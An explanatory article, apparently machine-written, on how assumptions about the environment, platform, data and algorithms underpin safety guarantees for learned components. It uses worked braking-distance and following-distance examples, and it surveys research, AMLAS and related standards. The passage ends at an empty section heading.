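# How assumptions about environment, sensors and data affect safety guarantees in machine learning

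## What does it mean for a safety guarantee to rest on assumptions?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program learns the rule for turning inputs into outputs from examples, instead of engineers writing it. A part whose behaviour comes from such training is a *learned component*, such as the pedestrian detector in a car or the fall detector in a smartwatch. When a learned component helps to steer, brake or raise an alarm, any claim that the whole machine is safe depends on conditions. For example, the car will stop in time if the road has enough grip, the camera lens is clean, and the people in the street look enough like those in the training images.

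A *guarantee* is a testable claim about the behaviour of the whole system, derived by proof, calculation or statistics. "The car stops before it reaches a pedestrian standing in its lane" could be a guarantee, but "the car is safe" can't be tested until somebody says what would count against it. An *assumption* is a condition that the derivation takes to be true but that could be false. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collects assumptions from research on cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose computers sense and act on the physical world. It excludes statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", because nothing that happens could clearly violate them.

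Engineers record some of their assumptions in an *operational design domain*, the stated conditions for which they designed the system, such as certain roads, a top speed, daylight and no snow. A guarantee usually needs more assumptions than these, for instance that the camera is correctly calibrated. A *safety case* is meant to bring all the assumptions together in a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in given conditions. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on software with learned components, describes the usual method, which is to split the main claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to gather evidence for.

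All these terms apply to the system, not the component. The chapter illustrates why with an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, it may do so at a higher pressure and cause a worse explosion. A valve that lets gas out in time does more for safety, even with thinner walls. Similarly, a more accurate detector is a more reliable part, but whether it makes a car safer depends on what the rest of the car does when the detector is wrong.

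### A program and the facts around it

The idea that a program secures nothing by itself predates the current interest in machine learning. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked it out in the 1990s while studying requirements, the statements of what a customer wants from a computer system. Their work led to "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", published in January 1997. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary based on that paper, distinguishes three terms. A requirement describes the world as people would like it to be because of the machine. Domain knowledge, or a domain assumption, describes the world as it is without the machine or in spite of it. A specification supports the requirement and is something programmers can implement directly.

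Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, puts the three into one line:

$$E, S \vdash R$$

E, S ⊢ R means that R can be deduced from E and S. Here E describes the surroundings, S is the specification and R is the requirement.

Jackson's example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at the right floor, but the program can't read the car's position directly. It can only set the motor's direction, switch the motor on and off, and read a sensor at each floor. Whether the car stops in the right place therefore also depends on facts about the equipment. When the motor is on and set upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds. Each floor's sensor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor goes off. A program that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on therefore leaves the car a quarter of an inch below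 the floor. Now suppose that wear lets the car coast for 11 inches. It stops 2.75 inches too high and passengers trip on the step, even though the program is unchanged and still meets its specification.

Jackson uses the sign ⊢ to require that R follow from E and S with no further knowledge of the surroundings. The statement "if E and S are true, then R is true" would be another claim about the world and would need its own support. His requirement gives a practical test for hidden assumptions, because any extra fact needed to get from E and S to R belongs in E. He adds that E must describe the surroundings as they will be once the system is running. Traffic patterns and people's habits change in response to new machines, so installing the system can make a previously accurate description false.

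### From a model to the real machine

Many guarantees for cyber-physical systems start from a model, such as equations of motion or a simulator. An engineer proves something about the model, and then has to say when the result carries over to the physical machine. Li and colleagues write this step as a formula with four ingredients. The real system is w. The conditions it meets in operation are e: lighting, road curvature, network delay, what other people do. The model is m. The material that engineers used offline, during design or checking, is x, which includes training data, calibration logs and networks trained beforehand. One combination of all four is u = (w, e, m, x). Then:

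$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \wedge (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w, e \models G)$$

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". Ĝ, the *abstract guarantee*, is a property that the model with its offline material either has or lacks. A theorem prover can establish it without anyone examining a real machine. G, the *operational guarantee*, is a falsifiable statement about the real system in its real surroundings. A is the assumption, the only term that may refer to all four ingredients at once. The full statement means that if the model has the abstract property and the assumption holds for this pairing of model and reality, then the real system has the property that people care about.

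Li and colleagues give "no distribution shift" as an example of an assumption that involves all four. The assumption is that what the real system observes in its surroundings (w, e) follows the same statistical distribution as the data x used to train and calibrate the model m. Statistical tests can show that this is false. If it is false, error margins computed from x may no longer cover the errors that occur in use.

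The formula allows any choice of A, but a careless choice makes it uninformative. If A is "the detector reports every pedestrian in time", the implication is easy to prove, but most of the safety claim has moved into the assumption, which nobody has proved. An assumption is useful when somebody can check it without already knowing whether G is true. Examples include assumptions about the grip of a road surface, a delay in milliseconds, or an error rate on a described set of images.

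### When an assumption is false

The formula means that G holds if A does. If A is false, G may still hold, by luck or because the design had a safety margin, but the reason for believing it is gone. Li and colleagues call an assumption a "necessary condition" for a guarantee to hold, which taken literally would mean that G fails whenever A does. Their formula supports only the weaker claim that the derivation of G needs A.

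A false assumption can create a hazard without causing an accident. *Safety* defines a *hazard* as a condition of the system that is necessary for an accident but not sufficient. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to set off. On a hot day, the air conditioning starts and speeds up the engine, so the handbrake releases although nobody meant to drive. The released handbrake is a hazard caused by the false assumption. The car may stay still on a level street, but it rolls if it is on a slope and no foot is on the pedal.

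*Gathering Requirements*, another chapter of the Carnegie Mellon textbook, describes how Lufthansa flight 2904 overran the runway after landing at Warsaw in 1993. The requirement was sound: thrust reversers, which turn engine thrust forwards to slow a plane on the ground, must not engage in the air. The software could not directly detect whether the plane was in the air, so the designers relied on a proxy. They took the plane to be on the ground if each landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or if the wheels turned faster than 72 knots. In rain and strong wind, neither condition held for several seconds after touchdown, because the wheels slid on a film of water and the wind kept the weight off one side. The program blocked the reversers, as its specification required. Van Lamsweerde is more cautious about the cause, writing only that a false belief linking turning wheels to a moving plane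 "might" have led to the accident. On either account, the proxy had the same flaw on earlier flights, but it did no harm until a landing for which it was wrong.

### What learning changes

Fang and Johnson (2019), in *Three Reasons Why*, compare two kinds of self-driving vehicle. The older kind carries stock around a warehouse along planned paths, away from people. The newer kind finds its own way among people and so has to recognise them. Let S now stand for the true state of the surroundings (not for a specification), X for the sensor, and Ŝ(X) for the value that the sensor yields. For a proximity sensor, which responds directly to the presence of an object,

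$$\hat{S}(X) + \varepsilon_s = S$$

where $\varepsilon_s$ is the sensing error. An engineer can test the sensor on a bench and find how large this error gets. The safety requirement then passes straight down to the part. If the vehicle must halt 50 cm short of an object and the sensor errs by at most 5 cm, the program halts at a reading of 55 cm.

No sensor measures "person". A camera delivers red, green and blue values, and some function F has to turn them into a verdict:

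$$F(Q(\hat{S}(X), \varepsilon_s)) + \varepsilon_F = S$$

Q(Ŝ(X), $\varepsilon_s$) denotes sensor data that are accurate to within $\varepsilon_s$, and $\varepsilon_F$ is the error added by the processing, F. Developers find it hard to work out F by hand, so they train a model to approximate it. The notation is loose, since "person" is not a number to which one can add an error, but it shows where the problem arises. The learned F is sensitive to the distribution of the data, the accuracy of the sensor and the model's own parameters. Bounding $\varepsilon_s$, for example by bench-testing the camera, therefore does not bound $\varepsilon_F$. *Safety* gives the example of a detector that reads a stop sign correctly until the sign is slightly rotated, the light is poor or the sensor has aged. Even a sharper camera could make the detector less reliable if the training images came from the old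 one.

The other difficulty is that Jackson's rule needs a specification, and nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. Engineers instead rely on examples and hope that the component will treat new inputs as the examples suggest. The guarantee therefore depends on facts about the data as well as facts about the world. *Gathering Requirements* gives the example of a watch that detects falls. Its makers gathered their training data in one network of senior homes, and a customer who falls on plush carpet at home produces a different pattern of acceleration. Another customer is embarrassed and tells the watch that she did not fall, so a real fall is labeled a false alarm in the next round of training. A programmer could not find either problem by reading the code.

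Fang and Johnson also conclude that a learned component can break its own requirement without making the system unsafe, or meet it without making the system safe. For the safety case, someone therefore has to work out how the component's requirement relates to the system's safety, using numbers for the particular machine.

### A braking car

Take a car that drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. Its camera takes ten images a second, and a learned component searches each one for people. Between the image in which it recognises the pedestrian and the moment the brakes bite, 0.5 s pass. The car then slows at 6 m/s². With speed v, delay t and braking a, the stopping distance is

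$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 15 \times 0.5 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 6} = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 \text{ m}$$

The car can first recognise the pedestrian at 40 m, which is 13.75 m more than it needs to stop. It travels 1.5 m between images, so if the first useful image is taken at exactly 40 m, the tenth is taken at 26.5 m and is the last from which the car can still stop. The detector needs to recognise the pedestrian in only one of these ten images, but this calculation does not give the probability that it misses all ten.

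In the terms of Li and colleagues, m is the equation together with the ten chances, and x holds the brake tests and test images behind its numbers. Ĝ is the result that a recognition in any of the ten images stops the modelled car short of the pedestrian. The real car on a real street is (w, e), and G is the claim that this car stops before it reaches this person. To get from one to the other, the calculation takes a good deal for granted:

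- The tyres and the road can deliver 6 m/s² all the way to standstill, which they may not do in rain or on a downhill stretch.
- The pedestrian stands still and is in plain view from 40 m, and does not step out from behind a parked van at 20 m.
- The car really travels at 15 m/s. Speed enters the equation twice, once squared, so a true speed of 16.5 m/s (10% more) lengthens the stopping distance to 30.9 m (18% more).
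- The 0.5 s is an upper limit and not an average. It has to cover taking the image, computing the result, sending the command and building up brake pressure, even when the computer is busy. Every extra tenth of a second costs 1.5 m, or one image.
- The camera delivers all ten images a second, through a clean lens that points where its calibration data put it.
- The range of 40 m, which engineers found on test images, carries over to this person in these clothes and this light, and whoever labelled those images did it correctly.
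- Nothing about this pedestrian defeats the detector in all ten images alike.
- The software brakes fully on a single recognition. If it waits for a second one in the next image, the first has to come by the ninth.

Some of these assumptions can be false without anyone getting hurt. If the delay is 0.8 s instead of 0.5 s and everything else is as stated, the stopping distance grows to 30.75 m and the original derivation no longer applies to this car. The car still stops in time, however, if the detector recognises the pedestrian in one of the first seven images. G also doesn't cover everything that can go wrong when all the assumptions are true. For example, the car may stop well short of the pedestrian and be struck from behind by a driver who was following too closely.

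## How are the assumptions behind a learned component classified and recorded?

The assumptions behind the braking car are about different things, so different people have to check them. A tyre engineer can measure the grip of a wet road, but that measurement won't reveal whether the test images carry the right labels. Sorting the assumptions tells a team whom to ask about each one and may show that it has overlooked a whole kind. A convenient division has four layers:

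- An *environmental assumption* is about the world outside the system, such as weather, road surface or the behaviour of other people.
- A *platform assumption* is about the system's own sensors, computers, actuators (the parts that move things, such as brakes) or timing.
- A *data assumption* is about the data that engineers used to train, calibrate or test.
- An *algorithmic assumption* is about the learned function, or about the method that engineers use to analyse it.

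The table gives three examples for each layer, all from the braking car. The last column gives a finding that would show each assumption to be false.

| Layer | Assumption | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | The road surface allows braking at 6 m/s² down to standstill | On a wet road, a car with sound tyres travels more than 18.75 m after the brakes bite at 15 m/s |
| Environmental | Pedestrians are in plain view from 40 m | Video from the car's routes shows somebody stepping out from behind a van 20 m ahead |
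| Environmental | A pedestrian in the lane stands still | The same video shows people walking towards the car |
| Platform | At most 0.5 s pass between image and braking | With the computer at full load, a timed run takes 0.6 s |
| Platform | The camera delivers ten images a second | The time stamps in its log contain a gap of 0.2 s |
| Platform | The car travels at 15 m/s when its speed sensor reads 15 | A radar gun at the roadside measures 16.5 m/s |
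| Data | The labels on the test images are correct | A second team relabels a random sample and finds pedestrians that the first team missed |
| Data | The test images resemble the streets where the car drives | A statistical comparison finds far more people in dark clothing on the streets than in the images |
| Data | The images behind the 40 m figure played no part in training | A search finds some of the same images in both sets |
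| Algorithmic | The detector never misses the same pedestrian in all ten images | It does so in one recorded approach |
| Algorithmic | A slight change in brightness doesn't turn a recognition into a miss | Engineers darken a test image by an agreed amount and the detector loses the person |
| Algorithmic | The stopping equation doesn't understate the distance | With measured speed, delay and deceleration, the equation gives 26 m but the car needs 28 m |

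These tests can refute an assumption but can't prove it. Even if a hundred timed runs finish in under 0.5 s, the next may take longer.

The rule that the software brakes fully after a single recognition was in the original list but does not belong in the table. Programmers wrote it, so it is part of Jackson's specification S, and they can check it by reading and testing the code.

The division into four layers is a working one, not a standard. Its closest published counterpart is probably in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022). That paper follows an earlier recommendation to write the safety requirements of a learned component as an *assume-guarantee contract*, which states what the component may rely on and what it then delivers. The component has to keep its guarantees whenever its inputs satisfy assumptions about its "environmental and technical context", which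 correspond roughly to the environmental and platform layers. The paper treats the training data and the trained model as parts of the system under examination, so it mostly treats the contents of the data and algorithmic layers as claims to support with evidence rather than as assumptions.

The line between an assumption and a supported claim is partly a matter of choice. "The labels are correct" is an assumption until someone checks it, and becomes a supported claim once a second team has relabelled a sample. *Synergy between Machine/Deep Learning and Software Engineering* (2020), a review of 891 studies, found it difficult to separate assumptions from requirements, risks and constraints, and noted that the studies rarely used the word "assumption". It also found that an assumption can be valid for one dataset but not another. For instance, researchers predicting software defects from the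 records of past projects assumed that new projects would have the same characteristics.

### Cases that touch several layers

Rain on a camera lens shows how the layers can overlap. Rain is weather and the lens is part of the platform, while the training images may or may not show what a wet lens does to a picture. It is hard to say which layer "rain on the lens" belongs to, because it is an event and not an assumption. The engineers have to write out each sentence that their derivation takes to be true, and can then sort the sentences:

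- Environmental: where the car drives, no more than 10 mm of rain falls in an hour.
- Platform: in such rain, the wiper keeps nine tenths of the lens clear.
- Data: the test images include pictures taken through a lens as wet as that.
- Algorithmic: the detector still recognises a pedestrian at 40 m when drops cover a tenth of the lens.

Each sentence can be false while the others are true, and each needs its own test.

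Small differences between machines raise a similar problem. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, expect slight deviations between training and use because of signal noise, production tolerances and recalibration. Suppose a factory mounts the cameras of a new series one degree lower than before, which its tolerances allow. The platform assumption "the camera points within one degree of its nominal direction" is still true, but the images now differ from those on which the engineers measured the 40 m. A data assumption may therefore have failed even though every part meets its specification.

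A poor sensor can also lead to a wrong label. To prepare training images, a person draws a box around each object and names its class. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that a missing or badly placed box can harm the detector's performance. If an old camera shows a distant pedestrian as a grey smear, the person may draw no box. This is a failed data assumption, because the false statement is "the labels are correct". It need not involve any platform assumption about the car, since the old camera may never have been in the car. The record should still include the cause, because it determines the remedy. If the picture doesn't contain enough information, a second labeller won't help, but a sharper picture of the same scene might.

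Some labels would remain doubtful even with a better camera. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the professional network Safety Critical Systems Club, gives the example of a person walking beside a bicycle, who could be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist. Labellers need a rule for such cases, and the rule has to suit how the car will use the label.

Assumptions about simulators are harder to classify. Developers use simulators to produce scenes that are rare or dangerous on real roads, and the National Academies call the mismatch between simulated and real data *sim-to-real shift*. "The simulated images resemble real ones closely enough" is a data assumption rather than an environmental one, even though a simulator contains a description of the world, because an error such as wet roads that don't reflect headlights is a fault in the training images. Engineers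 could test this assumption by recreating real scenes in the simulator and comparing how often the detector finds the pedestrian in each version. If the team also uses the simulator to check whether the finished car stops in time, the simulator's accuracy is an algorithmic assumption as well, because the simulator is then part of the method of analysis.

For *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, the Safety Critical Systems Club also distinguishes problems with the training environment from problems with the requirements. An inaccurate training environment may respond wrongly to an action, for example by letting a simulated car stop too quickly on ice. The club treats a reward that doesn't match what the developers want as a problem with the requirements. For example, a reward for short journeys may also favour late braking, and making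 the simulated ice more realistic would not correct this.

### Sorting by the source of error or by the response

Kläs and Vollmer (2018) divide the sources of uncertainty about a learned component's output into three layers, like those of an onion. The core is *model fit*, the uncertainty due to limitations of the learned model. The next layer is *data quality*, the uncertainty due to poor input while the component is in use. The outer layer is *scope compliance*, the uncertainty that arises when the conditions of use differ from those in which the developers tested the component.

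"Data quality" in this scheme refers to the images the camera takes in operation, not to the training labels. Rain on the lens therefore counts under data quality, and snow counts under scope compliance if the developers tested only in summer. The scheme has no separate layer for wrong training labels, which make the learned model worse and so contribute to poor model fit.

Each layer of the onion model adds uncertainty that developers can try to estimate. Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning* describes an attempt to do this for scope compliance. The developers used 1,500 batches of 50 samples each to fit a curve that relates the statistical distance between datasets to the component's error. They can then use the curve to estimate the component's error from a distance measured in use. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how varied the batches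 are. For example, images taken in fog might be no further from the original data, by the chosen measure, than images taken at dusk, but still cause the component to miss many more pedestrians.

The Safety Critical Systems Club classifies developers' objectives by level, rather than classifying assumptions. The *computation* level covers how software and computing hardware turn an input into an output, and developers at this level mostly try to prevent faults. At the *autonomy architecture* level, they fit such computations into a larger system that tolerates faults. At the *platform* level, they decide what the finished machine should and should not do. "Platform" here means the whole car, whereas a platform assumption concerns only the car's sensors, computers, actuators and timing.

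The club views the computation level from five angles: experience (the training data or training environment), task (the required performance), algorithm (the type of model and its settings), software, and hardware. Experience and algorithm are similar to the data and algorithmic layers. The platform level includes the environment, along with people and other things the machine interacts with.

A single false assumption can call for work at all three levels. Suppose the car meets a pedestrian whose clothes look like nothing in its training images. At the computation level, the developers should have protected the detector against harmful differences between training and use. At the architecture level, the system should tolerate inputs that don't fit the training data. At the platform level, someone should have defined acceptably safe behaviour, perhaps slowing down for any large object the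 car can't identify. The club's levels help developers decide what to do about a false assumption, which the four layers only help them find. The club says its objectives are based more on theory than on practice, and it doesn't yet regard them as proven through use.

### What researchers assume

Li and colleagues derived their classification from 104 papers from 2014 to 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance (checking and recovery while a system is operating). In each paper they marked the guarantees, the assumptions behind them, and any statement about what happens if an assumption fails. They looked for the word "assume" and for phrases such as "given", "subject to" and "provided that". They found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees.

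The study used *grounded theory*, a method from the social sciences in which researchers develop their categories while reading the material. The researchers drafted tags on a pilot batch, merged and split them until the definitions no longer overlapped, and then applied the final 14 to every paper. An assumption could receive more than one tag, so a time limit on a perception system counts under both timing and perception. Finally, they grouped the tags into four categories and coded 10–20% of the material twice to check for consistency.

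| Category | Tags | Share of all tags given |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | System abstraction (35.5%), model validity (14.3%), neural regularity, neural architecture | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Utility components and priors (10.0%), environment and agents (7.1%), human behaviour, faults and tampering | 19.0% |
| Physical | Initial or permitted states (6.0%), physical dynamics, actuation, timing | 18.7% |
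| Interface and estimation | Sensing, perception | 8.5% |

The percentages are shares of the 637 tags that Li and colleagues assigned, not of the 423 assumptions. "Utility components and priors" are fixed tools that a method relies on, such as simulators, risk maps or pretrained networks. The figures for the modelling category leave only about 4% for the two neural tags combined. These tags cover properties such as a bound on how fast a network's output can change.

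The braking car example includes assumptions about physical dynamics, system abstraction and model validity, which are easy to confuse. "Tyres and road can deliver 6 m/s²" is an assumption about physical dynamics, because its truth doesn't depend on the model. "The deceleration is constant" is an abstraction that engineers chose to simplify the calculation. "On dry roads, the equation predicts the stopping distance to within half a metre" is an assumption about model validity.

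Most of the modelling assumptions would fall into the algorithmic layer, because they concern the method of analysis. The data layer has no clear counterpart, because none of the 14 tags is specifically about training or test data, although Li and colleagues use "no distribution shift" as an example of an assumption. Anyone who used the tags as a checklist could easily forget to ask about labels.

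Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags. Perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind guarantees of performance or *feasibility* (that a workable plan exists). This is surprising, because a missed obstacle or an outdated detection can lead directly to a crash. Sensing assumptions were also scarce, and many analyses seem to assume accurate sensors without saying so.

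Li and colleagues single out Yang and Ozay's work on lost measurements as an exception. Yang and Ozay prove safety only when losses follow a limited pattern, such as at most *k* missing measurements in every window of *m*. For the braking car, the condition might be that the camera drops at most three of any ten consecutive images. An engineer can check that condition against a log, but can't do the same for "the camera works".

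The survey also found that many safety guarantees hold only for certain starting conditions. The braking calculation is an example, because it does not cover a car that is already 20 m from the pedestrian when the detector starts up.

Li and colleagues recommend a template for guarantees that involve chance:

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\Pr_{\Omega}[\text{guarantee}] \geq 1 - \alpha\right] \geq 1 - \delta$$

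The inner probability, over Ω, concerns chance events in use, and the outer one, over D, concerns chance in the collection of the data. With α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the statement means that if engineers repeated the data collection many times, at least 95% of the collections would lead to a car that stops in time in at least 99.9% of approaches. Engineers who write the statement this way must record separately the risk that the car meets an unlucky situation and the risk that the test data happened to make the car look safer than it is.

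The percentages describe these papers and may not describe engineering practice. Li and colleagues chose papers with explicit guarantees, which probably favours modelling and verification over work on perception or deployed machines. They also warn that "system abstraction" may have become a catch-all for assumptions that belong under sensing, perception or neural networks. Short page limits could explain some of the gaps, since an engineer may know a sensor's error and leave it out of a conference paper. The survey is good evidence that researchers often leave sensing assumptions unstated, but it can't show whether the builders of real cars do the same.

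### What practitioners do with assumptions

Some evidence on practice comes from Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*. They interviewed 22 people who work with machine learning, mostly engineers, data scientists and managers, for about an hour each, and also asked for their comments on passages from the documentation of three large language models.

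Nearly all participants start a project with less information than they need and learn about their assumptions as they go. They tend to look for a false assumption only after something surprising happens. One technical lead's team got much better results than expected and suspected that information about the right answers had leaked into the input. A safety engineer can't rely on surprise. If the same people label the training and test images, and label only the pedestrians they can see clearly, the detector gets a good but unremarkable score and nobody investigates.

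The participants' records were mostly informal. Some organisations gave assumptions a separate section in their design documents, while other people mentioned them briefly in a change log. Few updated the record after acting on an assumption. Another technical lead said he rewrites an assumption until it is short and clear, and later forgets what he meant. Who writes the record also matters. A data scientist in the study treats a language model's safety reports like "terms and conditions" and goes straight to the technical documentation.

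Mothilal and colleagues propose recording each assumption with its *target*, the conclusion it is meant to support. "The test images are representative" is hard to check because it doesn't specify what they should represent. With a target, the assumption might become "The detector's range of 40 m holds in use because the test images show the same mix of clothing, light and distance as the car's routes." A reviewer can then compare the images with the routes, and if the mix changes, the team knows to revisit the 40 m range.

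The 22 participants were not a representative sample, and the published breakdown of their roles lists no safety engineers. Firms that have to convince a regulator may keep better records. The study still shows what a safety team may receive when it asks a machine-learning team for its assumptions.

### Writing assumptions into a safety case

Researchers at the University of York developed a method that makes such records part of the development work. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide it into six stages:

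1. *Scoping*: decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet, and in what environment.
2. *Requirements*: translate them into requirements that developers can test on a model.
3. *Data management*: specify, collect and check the data.
4. *Model learning*: train candidate models and record the reasons for each choice.
5. *Verification*: test the chosen model on data that its developers have not used.
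6. *Deployment*: integrate it into the system and test the result.

At each stage, the team fills in a template for part of the safety case. The team draws these parts in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links claims to evidence and has separate boxes for assumptions, context and justifications. A claim relies on more than what is in the assumption boxes. For example, the description of the operating environment is in a context box, and the claim does not apply if that description is wrong.

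*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the method for a detector of stop signs. It starts with how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. The next step is to establish how many signs the car will meet over that distance. If one miss is acceptable and the car meets 200 signs, the detector may miss 0.5% of them. If the car's routes turn out to have 400 signs per 1,000 miles, the same detector, missing signs at the same rate, misses two. The number of signs is therefore an environmental assumption behind a requirement that seems to be only about the detector.

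The team also needs the top speed and the worst braking performance to work out how early the car must see a sign. In the worked example, the detector has to recognise a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 m of it, keep false detections below 1% of images, and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

If the 95% is an average over all signs, a detector could reach it by recognising 19 out of 20 signs in every image of them and the other, perhaps half hidden by a branch, in none. The car would then drive past that sign. To rule this out, the team has to apply the 95% to each sign separately or assume that misses don't cluster on particular signs.

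In the requirements stage, Paterson and colleagues replace these figures with a single score, *mean average precision*, which must be at least 0.90. The score combines how many objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit the objects. Because it doesn't measure distances in metres or stopping distances, the developers still have to show that a detector with this score meets the original requirements. They also have to show that the score holds across several levels of rain, fog, glare, general light, damage to the sign and obstruction of the view. The levels in the example allow 1,728 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3), and the data should cover each one that can occur.

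Paterson and colleagues then illustrate how a team might meet its data requirements. The images come from a different camera than the one in the car, so the team argues that the two cameras perform comparably and have the same resolution. The images also come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that don't occur on British roads. Because heavy rain is too rare in the collection, the team adds artificial examples. This fills the gap but adds the assumption that artificial rain affects the detector as real rain does.

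In the scoping stage, the team assumes that the engineers responsible for the whole system have correctly worked out what the learned component must do. This assumption fits none of the four layers because it concerns the quality of other people's work, not roads, sensors, data or algorithms. The layers would need a fifth heading for assumptions about the engineering process. Hawkins and colleagues leave the supporting argument to the safety case for the whole system, which is sensible as long as someone writes that argument.

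For the deployment stage, Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to record the key assumptions about the system and its environment and to monitor them in use. They give lighting as an example. If engineers measured the braking car's 40 m range in daylight, they could record the lowest light level among their test images and fit a light sensor that warns when the street is darker. Such a monitor may also make mistakes, particularly if it relies on another learned component.

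AMLAS covers only the learned component, and mainly models that finish learning before use. Hawkins and colleagues therefore tell users to combine it with standards for the whole system, such as ISO/PAS 21448 for road vehicles. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, also uses safety cases, and the National Academies cite it as a good example.

Standards bodies and regulators have also published documents specifically about machine learning. In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers the safety requirements for AI components, the data used to develop them and the argument that they are safe enough. For aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued the second edition of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The agency asks applicants to define an operational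 design domain for the learned component, as well as the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, and to specify how complete and representative the data must be. The standards organisations EUROCAE and SAE have worked together on a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for developing and certifying aviation products that contain machine learning.

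## What must be assumed about the surroundings?

The calculation for the braking car assumes that the pedestrian stands still. Some assumption about other people's behaviour is unavoidable, because no car can stay safe whatever they do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) illustrates this with a car that has other cars close in front, behind and on both sides. If one of them swerves into it, the car in the middle cannot get out of the way. This situation arises on every highway with more than two lanes, so a car that refused to enter it could not drive in ordinary traffic.

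A guarantee for a car in traffic therefore has to leave out some things that other people could physically do. Human drivers also leave them out when they drive past people on the pavement, any of whom could jump into the road. Drivers have a legal duty to take reasonable care, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, turned one reading of that duty into a mathematical model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. The model guarantees that the car will never cause a collision, as long as other road users keep within stated limits. One of its rules also requires the car to avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another. But the car can still be in a collision that it didn't cause. If a lorry driver falls asleep and runs into the back of it, the guarantee still holds, even if the passengers are hurt.

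### A safe following distance

The simplest case is a single lane in which no car reverses. A rear car drives at speed $v_r$ behind a front car at speed $v_f$, and the front car suddenly brakes. How far back must the rear car be to avoid hitting it? The answer depends on four limits:

- ρ is the rear car's response time, in seconds.
- $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ is the most that the rear car accelerates during that time.
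- $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ is the weakest braking that the rear car applies afterwards.
- $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ is the hardest braking that the front car applies.

In the worst case, the rear car is still speeding up when the front car brakes. During the response time it covers $v_r\rho$ at its original speed, plus $\frac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2$ from the acceleration. It is then travelling at $v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}}$, and its braking distance is the square of that speed divided by $2a_{\text{min,brake}}$. The front car also moves forward before it stops, by $v_f^2/(2a_{\text{max,brake}})$, and the rear car can use that stretch of road. The smallest safe gap is therefore

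$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

The sign $[\;]_+$ turns a negative result into zero, which matters when the front car is much the faster of the two.

The formula compares only the positions where the cars stop, so it needs an argument that they can't touch earlier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the front car brakes harder than the rear car. After the two speeds become equal, the front car is slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the beginning or the end.

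Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car responds in 0.5 s, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 - 25 \approx 40.4 \text{ m}$$

A rule of behaviour extends the guarantee to a whole journey. When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car may take up to the response time to react, and must then brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must stay stopped. The proof is by induction. The car starts from a safe gap, and each time the gap becomes unsafe, following the rule brings the car without a collision to another safe gap or to a standstill, where the same argument applies again. The car can also calculate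 limits for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest, which keeps the computation small in dense traffic.

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 m, not 25 m, and the rear car needs a gap of 45.4 m. With a gap of only 40.4 m, the rear car, braking at 4 m/s², hits the stationary front car at about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). The proof is correct and the software did what the proof requires, but the assumption about the front car's brakes is false. A false assumption does not always lead to an accident. If the rear car brakes at 5 m/s², for example, it stops about 6 m short of the front car.

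The four limits also concern different parts of the system and its surroundings. The response time is an assumption about the platform, while programmers can cap the acceleration in software. The rear car's braking depends on its brakes and the road. If a wet surface limits the rear car to 3 m/s² while the front car can still brake at 8 m/s², the gap has to grow to 58.8 m. The limit on the front car's braking is the hardest to check, because it concerns someone else's car, with unknown tyres. The formula also assumes exact values for the gap and both speeds, so measurement errors must be handled separately.

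### The price of caution

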